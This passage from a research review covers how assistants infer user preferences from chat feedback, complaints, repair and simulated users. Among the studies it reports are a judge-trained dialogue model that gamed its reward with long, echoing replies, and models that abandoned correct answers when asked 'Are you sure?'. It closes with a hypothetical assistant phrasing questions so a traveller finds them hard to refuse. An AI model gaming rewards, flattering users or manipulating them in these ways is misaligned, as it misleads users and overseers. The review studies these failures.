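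The reply is only partly convincing. Feedback on a planted error is accurate by design, because the model that planted the error also wrote the feedback. For real complaints, "fixed" means the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on real complaints (0.24, on the same scale as before). The study therefore shows that accurate complaints are useful and that a judge can easily miss their benefit, but it doesn't show how often real complaints are accurate.

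Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded about half of the real complaints because a model judged that they wouldn't apply to everyone with the same request. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Discarding such complaints is sensible if the aim is to improve a general assistant, but they are the more interesting half for learning an individual's values.

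### Assuming a noisily rational user

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels altogether. Suppose a user types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers give the model this objection as a hint and calculate how likely it would now be to produce each word of its original answer. Training then suppresses the words that have become less likely and reinforces those that have become more likely. If x is the conversation so far, y the answer, o the user's next message and π the model's probability, the score for the whole answer is

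log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x).

One model's win rate in comparisons on a general benchmark rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after it was trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7%, and the model became slightly worse at maths and coding. The method learns only from users who reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected collection had no second message from the user, and these users may have got what they needed or given up.

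In an appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues connect this score to the user's reward function. They assume that the user's next message is a noisily rational choice,

P(o | x, y) ∝ P(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)),

and that the model treats the message as evidence in the way Bayes' rule requires. The average score is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the user's average reward and Z(x, y) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They describe the assumptions as clearly idealised and offer the result as an interpretation.

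Even on these assumptions, a higher score needn't mean a happier user, because Z also depends on the answer. In an invented example, the user can type "Thanks" or "That's wrong", and the two are equally likely before the answer arrives. Typing the message that fits the answer is worth 1, and typing the other is worth 0. A good answer adds 5, whichever message the user types.

| | Average reward | log Z | Score |
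|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5.73 | 5.62 | 0.11 |
| Bad answer | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The 5 cancels out because it has no effect on what the user says. The score measures only how much the answer changes the user's next message, so an answer that prompts a complaint can score as high as one that prompts thanks.

The method works in practice because the prompt includes an instruction to use the user's message as a guide, so the model moves away from whatever the user complained about. The derivation leaves this instruction out. A strict Bayesian would treat a complaint as evidence that the answer had been bad, and so would give bad answers a higher probability. The gains therefore depend on how well the language model interprets complaints, and they are not evidence that users choose their messages to maximise a reward.

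### Predicting what people will say next

A more direct test is whether training on a reward makes a model talk like people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict the next line of everyday dialogues written by people. One approach trained the model to raise its score from a judge model, which rated how close each prediction was in meaning to the real next line and how much of that line's information it included. The other trained the model to give the real line a higher probability. They tried both approaches with and without letting the model write out some reasoning first.

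Reasoning complicates the second approach, because the probability of the real line y then depends on which reasoning z the model happens to produce. The researchers therefore maximised a lower bound:

log P(y | x) ≥ average over z of log P(y | x, z).

This method rewards reasoning that makes the real line more likely. Two people then compared lines from each trained model with the real ones, without knowing which were which.

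| Training | Mean log-probability of the real line | Comparisons the model won against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Judging by their size, these seem to be averages per token (a word or part of a word). If so, each token in the real line typically had a probability of about 3% before training. This fell to about 1% after training on the judge's score, and to far less with reasoning. Training on real lines raised it to 18%, or 29% with reasoning.

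The judge's scores rose throughout training even as the predictions got worse. The models learned to score well without sounding human, for example by writing very long replies, repeating what the other person had just said, or putting several alternative replies in brackets. The judge was the same small model that the researchers were training. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers didn't use for training because of the cost.

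This is good evidence that one proxy reward described human conversation badly, but not evidence that speakers have no reward function or that no reward could describe what they say. The judge scored how closely a prediction resembled a particular line, not what the speaker wanted.

Some of the fall in log-probability could also have happened with a perfect reward. Suppose people accept an invitation with "Sure" 60% of the time and "OK" 40% of the time. A model that maximises a reward in which "Sure" is slightly better will learn to say "Sure" every time. Because it gives "OK" a probability close to zero, its average log-probability on people's replies will be very low. A noisily rational speaker with the same reward would use both. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also found the judge-trained models' lines unnatural.

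The most successful method was a form of reward maximisation, with the log-probability of the real line as the reward. Some reward always fits human conversation, because if we set the reward of each line to the logarithm of how often people say it, a noisily rational speaker with β at 1 will reproduce human talk exactly. But this reward only restates what people say, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises again. A model could predict "Well, it's a bit early, but it could work" perfectly without showing whether the traveller wants the flight.

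### Repair between people and models

Assistants can learn more from a conversation if they notice when they have misunderstood. Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people and AI systems, from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model classified the messages, and the table shows how often each type occurred.

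| Type of message | With an AI assistant | With a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that AI assistants ask for clarification only a third as often as their users do. But people who played the assistant didn't ask more often than the AI systems. Their tasks were different, so they may have had less need to ask, and the researchers warn that this difference makes direct comparison difficult.

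Two other findings affect how a value learner should count complaints. In WildChat, users tried to fix a misunderstanding in 12% of their first replies, but in 30% of the messages that came right after another such attempt. Three complaints in a row may therefore all stem from one problem, and a system that treated them as independent evidence would become too confident. In 10.7% of sessions, users repeated or rephrased a request from the previous half hour. A system that looked at each session separately might conclude that a user who had abandoned a conversation was satisfied.

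The 2026 studies of repair found that models often handle it badly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of which had no answer. They challenged every reply in three ways, including "Are you sure?" and "Shouldn't it be 36?" GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also over 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek's R1 kept only 57% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

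"Are you sure?" is hard to interpret because people use it both to check an answer and to object to one politely. A training system that always treated it as disapproval would penalise correct answers. The model's reply can also make later feedback misleading, because if it gives up a correct answer and the user types "OK, thanks", the conversation log shows approval of a wrong answer.

Spoken requests can be missing a crucial word. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take speech as input would ask about missing information. The researchers masked the part of each recording that contained the answer to a question. Each response received a repair score of 1 for asking about the missing part, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. On one set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of questions correctly when the recordings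 were intact or harmlessly altered. When the answer was masked, its average repair score was 0.63 on that set and 0.11 on a second set. Most other models scored below 0.3 on both sets.

Newer models are now available and may do better. But if noise hides the number in "I'd rather leave at eleven" and an assistant learning the traveller's values guesses seven, it will record a preference the traveller never expressed.

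### Are people as polite to software?

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether people follow the norms of human conversation when they talk to AI. Users did correct AI assistants six times as often as they corrected people, which seems relevant because people usually give a speaker the chance to correct their own mistakes. The difference could mean that users are blunter with software.

But it could also mean that the AI systems made more mistakes. If they misunderstood 30% of the time, the people playing assistants misunderstood 5% of the time, and users corrected 60% of both groups' misunderstandings, the correction rates would be 18% and 3%, as observed. If both misunderstood 30% of the time, the same rates would mean that users corrected 60% of the AI systems' errors and only 10% of the people's. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to count the errors that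 users did not correct.

The scarcity of praise is equally ambiguous, because people also stop replying to a human assistant once they have what they need. A better test would give the same travellers offers they privately dislike, some from a person and some from software, and compare how often they hedge. If they refuse software plainly, the social penalty for refusing it (c) is close to zero, and an assistant can take their answers more literally. If they hedge just as much with software, chat logs have the same problem as recorded phone calls and also lack the pauses and tone of voice.

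### Users with preferences written in advance

Real users rarely reveal what they privately want, so some researchers train assistants on simulated users whose preferences the researchers have chosen. In *PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4 plays 128 invented people. One of them is Yining Luo, a design student worn out by her father's comparisons with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen rather than give advice, but the assistant in training isn't told this. According to her description, she opens up if the assistant listens, but gives shorter answers and withdraws if it offers advice.

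After each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 also judges how well the assistant satisfied the hidden preference. The best training method succeeded with 64 of 100 new characters, compared with 55 for a standard method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences never change during a conversation and that no humans checked the judge's scores.

This set-up assumes most of what is in dispute. Each simulated user has a fixed preference before the conversation starts, and both the user's words and the judge's scores depend on it. The speaker model is how Claude Sonnet 4 plays such a person. An assistant that learns to read these users has learned that speaker model, so its success can't show that real people talk the same way. For example, if a real student gives short answers because she is typing on a bus, the assistant may conclude that she is upset.

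Simulated users can also be much more direct than real ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues used them to test whether their method could adapt to an individual, and judges preferred the adapted model's answers over 95% of the time after 200 exchanges. But they instructed each simulated user to evaluate the assistant's response against the user's own preferences, in straightforward language. These users had no reason to soften their feedback, so the test left out the hedging that makes real preferences hard to infer.

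Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested it with real people. Each simulated user had one of a fixed list of preferences, such as wanting no questions, and each preference had its own reward function. In simulated programming tasks, training raised the proportion of sessions in which the assistant respected the user's preference from 69% to 89%. The assistant also learned to ask questions that users could answer easily, and hardly ever asked one that took a lot of work to answer.

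Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the assistant on real tasks. They gave it an average score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training, so some of the benefit carried over. However, it now asked more questions than the other models did, both easy and laborious, and some participants complained that its questions were excessive or generic. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to questions taking more effort for real users, who may have to look for the answers, than for simulated users, who have them in their instructions.

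A simulation could instead let the user's state change during the conversation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, give the example of a patient who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." The patient might be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping. Their system estimates the user's hidden state s from each message o, and predicts how the assistant's action a will change it:

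P(o, s | previous s, previous a) = P(s | previous s, previous a) × P(o | s).

This allows for wants that form during the conversation, which a fixed reward function doesn't. But P(o | s) is still a speaker model, and the system can be wrong about it in the usual ways. The system also chooses actions partly by how likely they are to produce the user responses its designers prefer. If a travel assistant's designers prefer that users say "yes", the assistant could make a "yes" more likely by finding the traveller a better flight, or by asking about the 7 a.m. flight in a way that is hard to refuse.
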